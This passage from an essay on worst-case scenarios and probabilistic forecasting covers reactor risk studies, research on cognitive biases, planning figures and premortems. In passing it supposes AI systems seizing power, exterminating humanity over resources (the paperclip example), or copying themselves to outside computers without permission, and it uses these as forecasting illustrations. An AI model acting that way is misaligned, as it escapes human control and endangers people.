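In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new study. Wellock writes that the commission's general manager hoped it would bury WASH-740. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report.

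No large accident had happened at an American commercial reactor, so Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate how often one would happen by counting past accidents. They broke each possible accident into smaller failures they had some data on. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or doesn't. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the faults that could cause it.

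Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough on its own, and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if they share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the chance of a burst pipe with no cooling is then about one in 900,000 per year. The team calculated 140,000 combinations of chains like this with data on weather and on where people lived.

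| Outcome | Chance per year, one reactor | Chance per year, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor core melts | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 10 early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| At least 100 early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 1,000 early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

A core meltdown would most likely cause less than one death. The largest accident in the study would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and do about $14 billion of damage, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team complained that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences, but their own largest death toll was almost the same as that of WASH-740, and the main change was that they gave it a probability.

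The comparison also leaves out later deaths, because the summary's charts, which compared reactors with fires, earthquakes and air crashes, counted only people who died soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance, the team expected about 170 additional fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Thirty years at that rate would bring about 5,000 deaths.

The team estimated that its probabilities could be off by about a factor of five in either direction. An outside review of the study, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, began in 1977. The University of Victoria's *Reports Summary Wash 1400* quotes the reviewers' conclusion that they couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The reviewers praised the method but objected to the "soothing tones" of the study's summary, according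 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The commission partly rejected the study in 1979.

Even so, the new study produced findings that WASH-740 could not have. Officials had long assumed that the chance of a meltdown was about one in a million, but the study's draft put it at 1 in 17,000, nearly 60 times as high. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems. Planners had paid too little attention to these more likely problems because they had concentrated on an enormous pipe break. Wellock credits the study with identifying weaknesses that later led to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

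### Warnings that prevent what they describe

Some people write about a disaster in the hope that their readers will prevent it. If the readers do, the warning looks like a mistake. Jonas anticipated this, and thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists when a disaster doesn't happen, since their warnings may have prevented it.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed a theory of "enlightened doomsaying" in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002). He thinks that people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't believe it, so more information won't make them act. He suggests they imagine the catastrophe as a fixed future, in enough detail to make it credible and repellent, and then work to avoid it. This sounds contradictory, because a disaster that people can avoid isn't fixed. Dupuy answers that even successful prevention must leave some chance of the disaster happening by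 accident, as he thinks nuclear deterrence does, and that this chance keeps people vigilant.

Dupuy's proposal makes a worst-case scenario sound like a forecast. That may persuade people who would ignore a mere possibility, but it also gives them a reason to stop listening if the disaster doesn't occur.

When successful prevention makes a danger look exaggerated, people call it the preparedness paradox. Before 2000, programmers corrected a great deal of software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Little went wrong, and some people later called the work an overreaction. The quiet New Year was weak evidence for that. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50% chance that the threat was serious, and that if it was, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing trouble. After a quiet New Year, she should lower the 50% only to

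(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 49%.

If nobody had repaired anything and the night had still been quiet, she could have concluded that the threat was never serious.

People whose alarms were false can also claim that their warnings worked. Testing that claim requires a comparison with places that faced the same threat and did little about it, and no such places exist when a disaster would affect the whole world. A forecaster can at least state the warning in two parts, for example a 30% chance of disaster if nobody acts and 2% if they do. Then, if people act and no disaster follows, that doesn't count against the forecast.

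Even a good safety record, like that of American nuclear power, gives little evidence of how unlikely a catastrophe is. About 100 reactors running for about 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years, without an accident on the scale that WASH-740 described. If the true chance of one per reactor-year were 1 in 500, the probability of such a record would be 0.03%, so the true chance is almost certainly lower than 1 in 500. But the probability would be 67% if the chance were 1 in 10,000, and 99.6% if it were one in a million. The record is therefore weak evidence for choosing between these two chances, though one is 100 times the other. It also doesn't show how many accidents the industry avoided because people feared them.

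### Inaction has a worst case too

Delay is often unsafe, but the release example assumed it was safe. A medicine that regulators hold back can't save anyone, and a country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. Rasmussen's team noted that nuclear plants did less environmental harm than fossil-fuel plants in most respects, although an accident could be worse. Sunstein's central objection to strong precaution is that a rule against anything that might cause a catastrophe forbids every option, including doing nothing, if every option might cause one.

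A negligible risk can also reverse the choice under maximin. Suppose that delay has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 20,001, perhaps because a rival releases something more dangerous in the meantime. The worst result of delay is now slightly worse than the worst result of release, so the maximin choice is release, even though release still has a 1% chance of losing 20,000. The expected value of delay is still almost exactly 60, and that of release is still −101.

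Defenders of worst cases can accept this and write one for each option. That makes the comparison fairer, but the decision then depends on how likely and how bad the two disasters are. Jonas's rule helps least when both options threaten humanity.

### When remote disasters take over

Expected value has a weakness at the other extreme, when a tiny probability is paired with an enormous loss. In the release example, success gains only 40 more than delay. If the chance of disaster is one in a billion, a loss of about 40 billion is enough to make delay the better choice. Anyone who wants to stop the release can imagine a loss that large, and a larger one if somebody lowers the probability. The decision then depends on the largest loss anyone has imagined. Even the "one percent doctrine", which treats a 1% chance of a terrorist catastrophe as a certainty, sets a minimum probability.

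One reply is that if someone can invent a one-in-a-billion catastrophe that follows from releasing a technology, someone else can invent one that follows from delaying it, and without evidence to separate them the two should roughly cancel out. A worst-case scenario should therefore count for more when its author can point to a mechanism that works in only one direction. A reactor, for example, can leak radioactive material only if someone builds it.

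Another approach is to ignore anything below some minimum probability. The Atomic Energy Commission did this when it left the most severe accidents out of its environmental assessments, arguing that their probability was about one in 100 million. Wellock recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency pressed the Commission to support that figure with more than judgement.

Experts are also most likely to be wrong when they estimate very small probabilities. General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, at least 40 billion times as high. Even a small chance of such an error can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a calculation gives one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the method is faulty and the true figure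 is 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

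## The case for forecasting with probabilities instead

Critics of worst-case scenarios often agree that people are too optimistic. They object that a vivid disaster story replaces this error with another, because people who read or write the story come to think the disaster is likely. They would rather have forecasters estimate probabilities directly, and they can point to several decades of experiments on how stories distort those estimates.

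### Detailed stories seem more likely

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Judging the combination more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters commit it.

In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The forecasters also answered a pair of questions about oil, and 245 Canadian students answered a pair about floods.

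| Outcome | Average estimate | Same outcome with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |

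Tversky and Kahneman think people start from how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, so starting there raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. Adding causes and details to a worst-case scenario may therefore make it seem more probable to readers, even though it makes the scenario less probable.

A defender of scenarios can point out that different people answered the two questions, so no single forecaster contradicted herself. But a break in relations for any reason must be at least as likely as a break together with an invasion, so at least one group was badly wrong, though the experiment doesn't show which. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and perhaps the first group forgot about it. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the story reminded the second group of a real danger.

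*Burdensome Details*, an essay about the experiment, advises forecasters to cut their estimate by a factor of at least four when a question joins two events with "and", and to think of possible causes before they estimate the chance of an outcome. The first habit would have lowered the 0.47% estimate, and the second would probably have raised the 0.14% estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. But they call it "highly misleading" to use scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

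They also found that changing the wording can reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When the researchers asked other students "how many of the 100 participants" fell into each category, 25% made the mistake. Among another set of students, who also estimated how many of the men were over 55, 11% did.

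A scenario writer could borrow this wording and say that the scenario comes true in about 3 of every 1,000 possible futures. But readers can picture 100 men in a survey more easily than 1,000 futures, so the wording may help them less here.

### Listing the ways something could happen

People also tend to give an event a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In one of their studies, people put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%, although the three categories together cover the same deaths as "natural causes".

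In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it feels. If s(A) is the support for one possibility and s(B) the support for its alternative, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose someone asks a manager how likely a product launch is to fail. For her, failure has a support of 20 and success has 80, so she says 20%. A colleague then describes three ways the launch could fail, with supports of 15, 13 and 12. Failure now has a total support of 40, and her estimate rises to 40/120, or 33%, though she may have learned nothing new. If the colleague also describes several ways the launch could succeed, doubling the support for success to 160, her estimate returns to 20%. A worst-case scenario describes only failure in detail, so the theory predicts that it will raise readers' estimates of the chance of failure.

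Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect among doctors. They gave 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack and asked each to estimate the chance of one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
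| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Each group's estimate was also higher than the outcome's frequency in the medical literature. The physicians thus overestimated the probability of whichever outcome they were considering, good or bad.

An experiment with 59 junior doctors at Stanford is more favourable to scenarios. The doctors assessed the case of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they put "none of the above" at 50%. Redelmeier and colleagues split up that last category for the other half by naming appendicitis and two other illnesses. These doctors gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69%, and their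 average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. Appendicitis is an obvious possible cause of pain there, so the longer list may well have improved their judgement.

Longer lists can affect decisions too. When Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students that a patient with a fever and a headache might have sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When the researchers also named several serious illnesses, 32% did. A defender of worst-case scenarios would say they are meant to change decisions in this way.

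Both sides can therefore cite the experiments as support. Describing a disaster makes people judge it more likely, which corrects their estimate if they had overlooked the disaster but distorts it if they had already allowed for it. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at the same level of detail, which would mean describing uneventful futures as fully as disasters.

Support theory also has exceptions. It predicts that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people assign to them will add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues found this when some students judged the heart patient's chance of surviving his stay (78%) and others judged his chance of dying (21%). But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report cases in which such pairs add up to less than 100%.

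### When experts work through scenarios

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for about two decades, tested how scenarios affected the experts' judgment. In one exercise, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists judged the possible futures of Canada, including whether Quebec would secede, and considered detailed scenarios of how these futures might come about. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but after the experts had worked through the scenarios, the total was well above one. They had found each story plausible and raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

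Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but reading scenarios inflated their probability estimates more than it did the hedgehogs', apparently because foxes could see some merit in every story. Scenarios written to open readers' minds may therefore mislead the most open-minded readers most easily.

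Defenders often suggest publishing several scenarios, so that no single one dominates. Tetlock's results suggest that this can make several futures seem too likely instead of one. Forecasters can scale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Dividing each of the physicians' four estimates by 1.64, for example, gives about 9%, 16%, 34% and 42%. These numbers are consistent but may still be wrong. If a set of scenarios contains four disasters and one quiet future, support theory implies that readers will give disaster too large a share, even if the probabilities add up to 100%.

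### Fear and the one percent doctrine

Stories can also make people ignore probability altogether, the probability neglect that Sunstein warns against. His 2002 article on it draws on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 when it was 99%. To avoid losing $20 at the same odds, the answers were $1 and $18. The odds affected people's answers much less when they imagined pain than when they stood to lose money.

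If a worst-case scenario about AI frightens readers in the same way, adding a probability may not help much, because readers may fear a 0.1% chance nearly as much as a 10% chance. But the participants only imagined the shock and had no practice in putting a price on one. An official who compares risks for a living might do better.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a small probability as zero. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper on fictional scenarios in security policy, gives the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example. American agencies had been warned that someone might use aircraft as weapons but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. A frightening scenario might have corrected that mistake.

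After the attacks, some officials went to the other extreme. The journalist Ron Suskind attributes the "one percent doctrine" to Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, who was discussing the chance that terrorists were getting help to build a nuclear weapon. Montgomery and Nelson blame the doctrine for the government's extreme vigilance about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and call this a tragic example of possibilistic thinking "taken to its limit". The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles.

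Suppose an attack would cost 1,000 and preventing it would cost 50. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 10, so prevention costs five times as much as it saves. Anyone who treats the 1% as a certainty will expect to lose 1,000 and conclude that prevention is well worth the 50. By the same reasoning, a 1% chance that an invasion would end in disaster should also have counted as a certainty.

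Many defenders of worst cases would reject the doctrine because, like Clarke, they also want to use probabilities. But the doctrine shows how people can misuse a worst-case scenario even when they know its probability.

### Fictional scenarios in security planning

Montgomery and Nelson do see a use for scenarios. They argue that when nobody can estimate the probabilities, possibilistic thinking stops planners from inventing numbers or considering only familiar threats. It can also show them how bad an outcome would be and what might lead to it. In 2001 American officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients and that state and federal authorities would come into conflict, which was useful to know whether or not an attack was likely.

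But leaving out the probabilities doesn't stop people from forming their own. Montgomery and Nelson list several biases that can affect them:

- **Anchoring.** Planners fix on one scenario and judge everything else by it, even when they have several to choose from.
- **Availability.** A scenario seems likelier if it resembles something that planners remember, so they prepare for the last war.
- **Confirmation.** Planners give more weight to events that fit the scenario they already believe in.
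- **Fear and loss.** A terrifying outcome, or any large loss, matters more to people than its probability justifies.
- **Representativeness.** A detailed story that fits people's view of the world seems probable, which leads to the conjunction fallacy.

They expect AI doomsday stories to be especially hard for planners to handle because the imagery is so frightening. Their example of a distracting scenario is the paperclip apocalypse, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips exterminates humanity in a struggle over resources. They find it "extraordinarily implausible", but people remember it because it is darkly funny, and this draws attention away from more likely dangers. They consider an AI that deliberately seizes power to be one of these, so they don't dismiss alarming scenarios in general.

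Worst cases can also distort priorities for years. Montgomery and Nelson cite research by Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios RAND wrote in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, an event she considered highly unlikely. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental launch more likely.

RAND had good reason to study surprise attacks, though, because a country that wants to deter an enemy has to show that it could strike back even after the most damaging first blow. This justifies some scenarios about a surprise attack, but it doesn't explain why nine in ten were about one. Even a crude estimate of how likely each kind of war was might have led RAND to study the other kinds more.

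Montgomery and Nelson recommend that planners commission a varied set of scenarios, including dull ones, from people who know the technology. Each should be a "minimal rewrite" of the future that avoids sudden breakthroughs and does not assume that armies will adopt AI quickly or perfectly. It should still be creative enough to give readers a new idea, and if it borrows from science fiction, the author should say so. President Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller with a biologically implausible premise.

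The advice about breakthroughs is hard to apply to AI. Montgomery and Nelson would exclude scenarios that depend on machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. This avoids fanciful scenarios, but in a fast-moving field it can also exclude what actually happens, and a cautious scenario may be out of date within a few years.

### The American rule on worst-case analysis

US federal agencies have to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for cases in which an agency lacked important information and couldn't obtain it at a reasonable cost. If the agency still wanted to proceed, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

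The rule already included the remedy that defenders often propose, attaching a probability. But it applied only when information was missing, and agencies then often had little basis for a probability. The rule also didn't specify how bad the worst case had to be. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the effects of a supertanker losing its entire cargo in Galveston Bay, although the Corps considered this very unlikely.

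The council withdrew the requirement in 1986 because it thought the rule led to endless speculation and distracted agencies from likelier harms. The new rule required agencies to discuss "reasonably foreseeable" effects. These still included low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis was based on credible scientific evidence and not pure conjecture.

The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents argued that it should have analysed the worst case for the local mule deer. The court unanimously rejected their argument, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act had never required a worst-case analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality was entitled to replace its rule. The court was interpreting a statute, so its decision doesn't show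 that worst-case analysis is bad planning. Critics can more fairly cite the Council on Environmental Quality's decision to abandon the method after trying it for eight years.

Defenders of worst-case scenarios can answer that the council should have said how bad a case agencies had to consider. The UK's "reasonable" worst cases are meant to set that limit, but one of the UK's figures caused a different problem.

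### The swine flu planning figure

In July 2009, a few months after swine flu reached Britain, the government published a planning assumption of up to 65,000 deaths. The figure came from a simple calculation. Officials assumed that 30% of the population might fall ill and that up to 0.35% of those people might die. With a population of about 62 million, that gives

62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 = 65,100.

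Officials meant the planning figure as an upper limit, so that hospitals and mortuaries could prepare, but many people took it as a prediction. Dame Deirdre Hine's official review of the response, published in 2010, put the number of deaths at 457, less than 1% of that figure.

The two numbers are answers to different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the planners were wrong. Officials had also published a lower assumption, that 0.1% of those who fell ill would die, or about 19,000 people. As evidence arrived, they cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths in September and then to 1,000 in October. Hine judged the overall response proportionate.

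The government explained what the 65,000 figure was for, but people still read it as a forecast, which suggests that a label is not enough. A parliamentary committee that examined the episode in 2011 recommended that the government put more emphasis on the most probable scenario. If officials had also published a median estimate and the chance of exceeding each figure, readers would have had a better number to treat as the prediction. But in July 2009 nobody knew how deadly the virus was, so a median estimate might also have been far off.

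### Questions that someone can score

The critics' alternative starts with questions that have a clear answer by a certain date. "AI causes chaos in the power grid" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether it had happened. A forecaster could ask instead whether the national regulator will report, before the end of 2028, that an AI system cut off power to more than 100,000 people without an instruction from a human operator. Someone also has to decide in advance how to settle the question if the regulator publishes no report.

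Forecasters then state a probability, and once the answer is known they receive a score. A common choice is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the power cut has a 20% chance. If she says so, she will score 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so she expects an average of

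0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance of happening, and her forecast will be graded by its Brier score, where lower is better. If she says 50% to alarm people, she will score 0.25 whatever happens. If she says 5% to reassure them, she can expect about 0.18. She can expect her best score, 0.16, by saying 20%, so she has an incentive to report what she believes. Someone who writes a worst-case scenario without a probability has no such incentive, because it can't be scored this way.

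Forecasters need feedback on many questions before they can check their calibration. Weather forecasters get it every day, but feedback in politics and technology is much slower, and experts' results there have often been poor. The Communications of the ACM column summarises Tetlock's main study, in which 284 experts made 27,450 predictions and on average did no better than random guessing. Celebrity experts tended to do worse than that, and "humble" ones slightly better.

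Defenders of scenarios see this as a reason not to trust experts' probabilities. Critics reply that Tetlock could discover how bad the predictions were only because they were testable. He and his colleagues later ran forecasting tournaments with thousands of volunteers and found that a short training course and regular scoring made people more accurate. Most of the tournament questions concerned events within about a year, so feedback came quickly.

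The method works least well for rare disasters, the main subject of worst-case scenarios. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second is wrong by a factor of ten, which could reverse the decision in the release-or-delay example, yet her expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than the first forecaster's. With a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens, her expected score would be about 25% worse. Even then, it would take hundreds of similar questions to tell the two apart reliably.

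For an unprecedented event, there may be no similar questions. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns about the dangers of AI. He once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He later called this "complete gibberish" and asked where he had got the numbers. The forecast met the critics' first demand by giving a probability and a deadline, but its precise figures hid the fact that he had been guessing.

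A forecaster can show this kind of doubt by giving a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, or by explaining what evidence would change her mind. She can also forecast earlier events that would make a disaster more likely, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission. People can check these forecasts within a few years, although they can't check her estimate of how often such an event would lead to catastrophe. To make that estimate, she has to imagine how the catastrophe would unfold.

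## Does writing a pessimistic scenario change the forecast?

Imagining a failure can change a forecast in several ways, and people who recommend premortems or worst cases often fail to distinguish them. Suppose the phone company's team expects its AI assistant to be ready in 6 months, with a range of 5 to 8. The team is 80% sure the launch will succeed and can name four things that might go wrong. After an hour of imagining failure, the team might name 12 problems, become only 65% sure of success, widen its range to between 5 and 14 months, or move its central forecast to 9 months.

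Each of these changes can happen without the others. A team with a longer list of problems may decide that it can fix them all and keep the date. Lower confidence improves the forecast only if the team was too confident before. For example, if 90% of such launches succeed, an estimate of 65% is worse than one of 80%.

A wider range can matter even if the central forecast doesn't change. In the earlier lognormal example, with a median of 12 months, raising sigma from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the median unchanged but raises the 95th percentile from 32 months to 53 and the expected value from 14.4 months to 18.

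The planning fallacy is mainly an error in the central forecast, since people expect to finish earlier than they do. The best way to test whether a worst-case scenario corrects this error is therefore to see if people who write one predict later and more accurate dates.

### Writing about one's own deadline

The thesis students in the earlier study named a worst-case date, but nobody asked them to describe what would go wrong. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) had students write full scenarios. In the first of five experiments, 78 undergraduates each picked an assignment due within three weeks and were randomly assigned to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would finish it. They then gave the date they would finish if that account came true, followed by the date they really expected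 to finish.

| Average | Realistic story | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Finish if the story came true | 1.4 days early | 2.4 days early | 0.7 days late |
| Finish the student really expected | 1.1 days early | 1.5 days early | 1.4 days early |
| Actual finish | 0.3 days early | 0.5 days late | 0.1 days early |
| Student's rating of the story's plausibility (0–10) | 8.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

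The students who wrote worst-case stories each described about six problems that they said would make them miss the deadline. They then predicted that they would finish more than a day early, slightly sooner than the students who had written realistic stories predicted for themselves. Based on the published statistics, the type of story explains about 3% of the variation in the students' predictions, only slightly more than chance alone would produce.

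Only about 27 students wrote each kind of story, worst-case or realistic, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The averages and spreads are consistent with worst-case stories leading students to predict finishing up to about 0.6 days later than realistic stories do. But students finished 1.3 days later than they predicted, on average, so even a 0.6-day delay in their predictions would have removed less than half of the bias.

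Perhaps the students ignored their worst cases because they found them far-fetched. Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore tried a gentler method with 107 other students. Each student described how an assignment would go, then imagined that it had gone differently and wrote a second story, then a third in the same way. The later stories contained more problems, although nobody had told the students to be pessimistic. The students still based their real predictions almost entirely on the first story. They rated the third story only 3 out of 10 for plausibility, but its dates were right on average. The 92 students whose finishing times the researchers learned finished an average of 0.98 days early. Their third stories had implied finishing 0.94 days early, and their real predictions 1.79 days early.

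The scenario that students believed least gave the best estimate for the group. As with the theses, though, dates that are right on average may be far off for individual students.

The order of the stories made little difference either. In a third experiment, with 99 students, some wrote a best case and then a worst case, some did the reverse, and some wrote nothing. Those who began with the worst case predicted they would finish 1.2 days early, compared with 2.0 days for those who wrote nothing, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

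Newby-Clark and colleagues found no sign that students who wrote worst cases finished sooner than the others. They should have finished sooner if writing a worst case helps people avoid the problems it describes, which is one way it could be useful without changing the forecast.

### Believable stories and other people's deadlines

Worst cases in these experiments were gloomier and less believable than the other stories, so it was unclear which quality made students ignore them. Newby-Clark and colleagues tested these qualities separately in a fourth experiment, with 98 students at the University of Waterloo who had to file a Canadian tax return by April 30. Each student wrote a story in which they posted the return either on April 2, with everything going well, or on April 30, with everything going badly. The researchers told half of each group to use likely events and the other half to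 use unlikely ones. They told the students that the stories were for a study of how people detect exaggeration, so that nobody would feel obliged to make a prediction that matched their story.

For the fifth experiment, another 98 students each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer had really finished.

| Story | Writer's prediction, days before the deadline | Reader's prediction, days before the deadline |
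|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, likely events | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic, unlikely events | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic, likely events | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic, unlikely events | 15.8 | 9.3 |

People who wrote believable optimistic stories expected to finish 7.6 days sooner than people who wrote unbelievable ones, a difference of just over half a standard deviation. For pessimistic stories the difference was only 1.8 days, which could be due to chance. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people disregard a bad outcome even when they find it believable, because they want to finish early and assume they will get around any obstacle, for example by borrowing a friend's computer if theirs breaks.

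Every group in the fourth experiment wrote a story, which weakens this conclusion. Nobody knows what the writers would have predicted without one, so writing a believable pessimistic story may have made them a little more cautious.

The readers reacted to the stories much more strongly than the writers did. Those who read a pessimistic story expected the writer to finish 15 days later than those who read an optimistic one, and the type of story explained about a third of the variation in their predictions. Neither group of readers predicted accurately in the cases where the researchers knew the actual dates. Readers of optimistic stories expected the return to be ready 20.4 days before the deadline, but it was ready 10.9 days before. Readers of pessimistic stories expected it 6.1 days before the deadline, and it was ready 13.4 days before. The writers' own predictions were too optimistic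 by only 3.4 days on average.

The stories led readers to make these errors even though they had seen the instructions to the writers and knew that a researcher had asked for a gloomy story, and in some cases an unlikely one. The swine flu planners had a similar problem when people took their upper limit as a prediction.

Newby-Clark and colleagues think the readers took pessimistic stories seriously because the readers had no stake in the outcome. Another explanation is that the writers knew their own habits and paperwork, while the readers had little information besides the story. Newby-Clark and colleagues reply that everybody knows the steps in a tax return. That seems only a partial answer, since tax returns are often delayed by the habits of the person filing rather than by the form.

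How much control people have over an outcome may also affect whether a pessimistic scenario changes their forecast. A student has more control over meeting a deadline, for example by staying up all night, than a voter has over an election. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite two studies in which imagining or explaining an outcome changed people's forecasts, even when they didn't want that outcome. In a 1978 study, Carroll asked people to imagine that Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter would win the 1976 US presidential election. In a 1985 study, Hoch asked graduating students to explain why their job search might go well or badly.

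The effect also seems to depend on who writes the scenario. In the studies that Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed, people who wrote their own alternative scenarios sometimes became less confident in their forecasts. In other studies, people became more confident when researchers gave them scenarios. In one of these, a 1987 study of sales forecasting by Schnaars and Topol, the scenarios did not improve accuracy. Perhaps forecasters who receive a good case and a bad case assume that somebody has already worked out the limits and that the outcome must lie between them.

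### Finding more reasons for failure

Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30%. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". His source was a 1989 paper by the psychologists Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that people in the study gave about 30% more reasons, but the psychologists did not assess the quality of those reasons. The experiment therefore does not support the word "correctly".

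Certainty contributed more to the increase than hindsight did. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People wrote longer explanations, with more specific episodes, when they treated the event as certain.

A worst-case scenario usually presents its outcome as plausible, not certain. Dupuy's advice to imagine a catastrophe as a fixed future would add that certainty. *Improving Planning*, Peabody's 2017 master's thesis at Michigan Technological University, compared the premortem with a "Worst-Case Scenario Method". In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced about the same number of reasons the plan might fail. In another, 82 people evaluated a complicated and unfamiliar plan, and those who held a premortem gave more reasons. The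 methods also led people to think of different kinds of problems, so a team might benefit from using both.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) tested the quality of the reasons. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams had training in the premortem and others in ordinary brainstorming, and each had 45 minutes. A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. The plan came from a real case, and premortem teams also identified more of the serious surprises that the people in charge had missed.

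This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, and it comes from professionals. But 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams, and teammates influence each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 101. The comparison was also with brainstorming, which doesn't specifically ask people to look for failure.

One of Peabody's experiments also measured performance. Fifty-two Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with time limits, using a premortem in half and a standard military method of checking plans in the other half. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. The premortem appears to have improved their plans, as Klein designed it to do, but the results don't show whether it improved their forecasts.

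### Losing confidence in a plan

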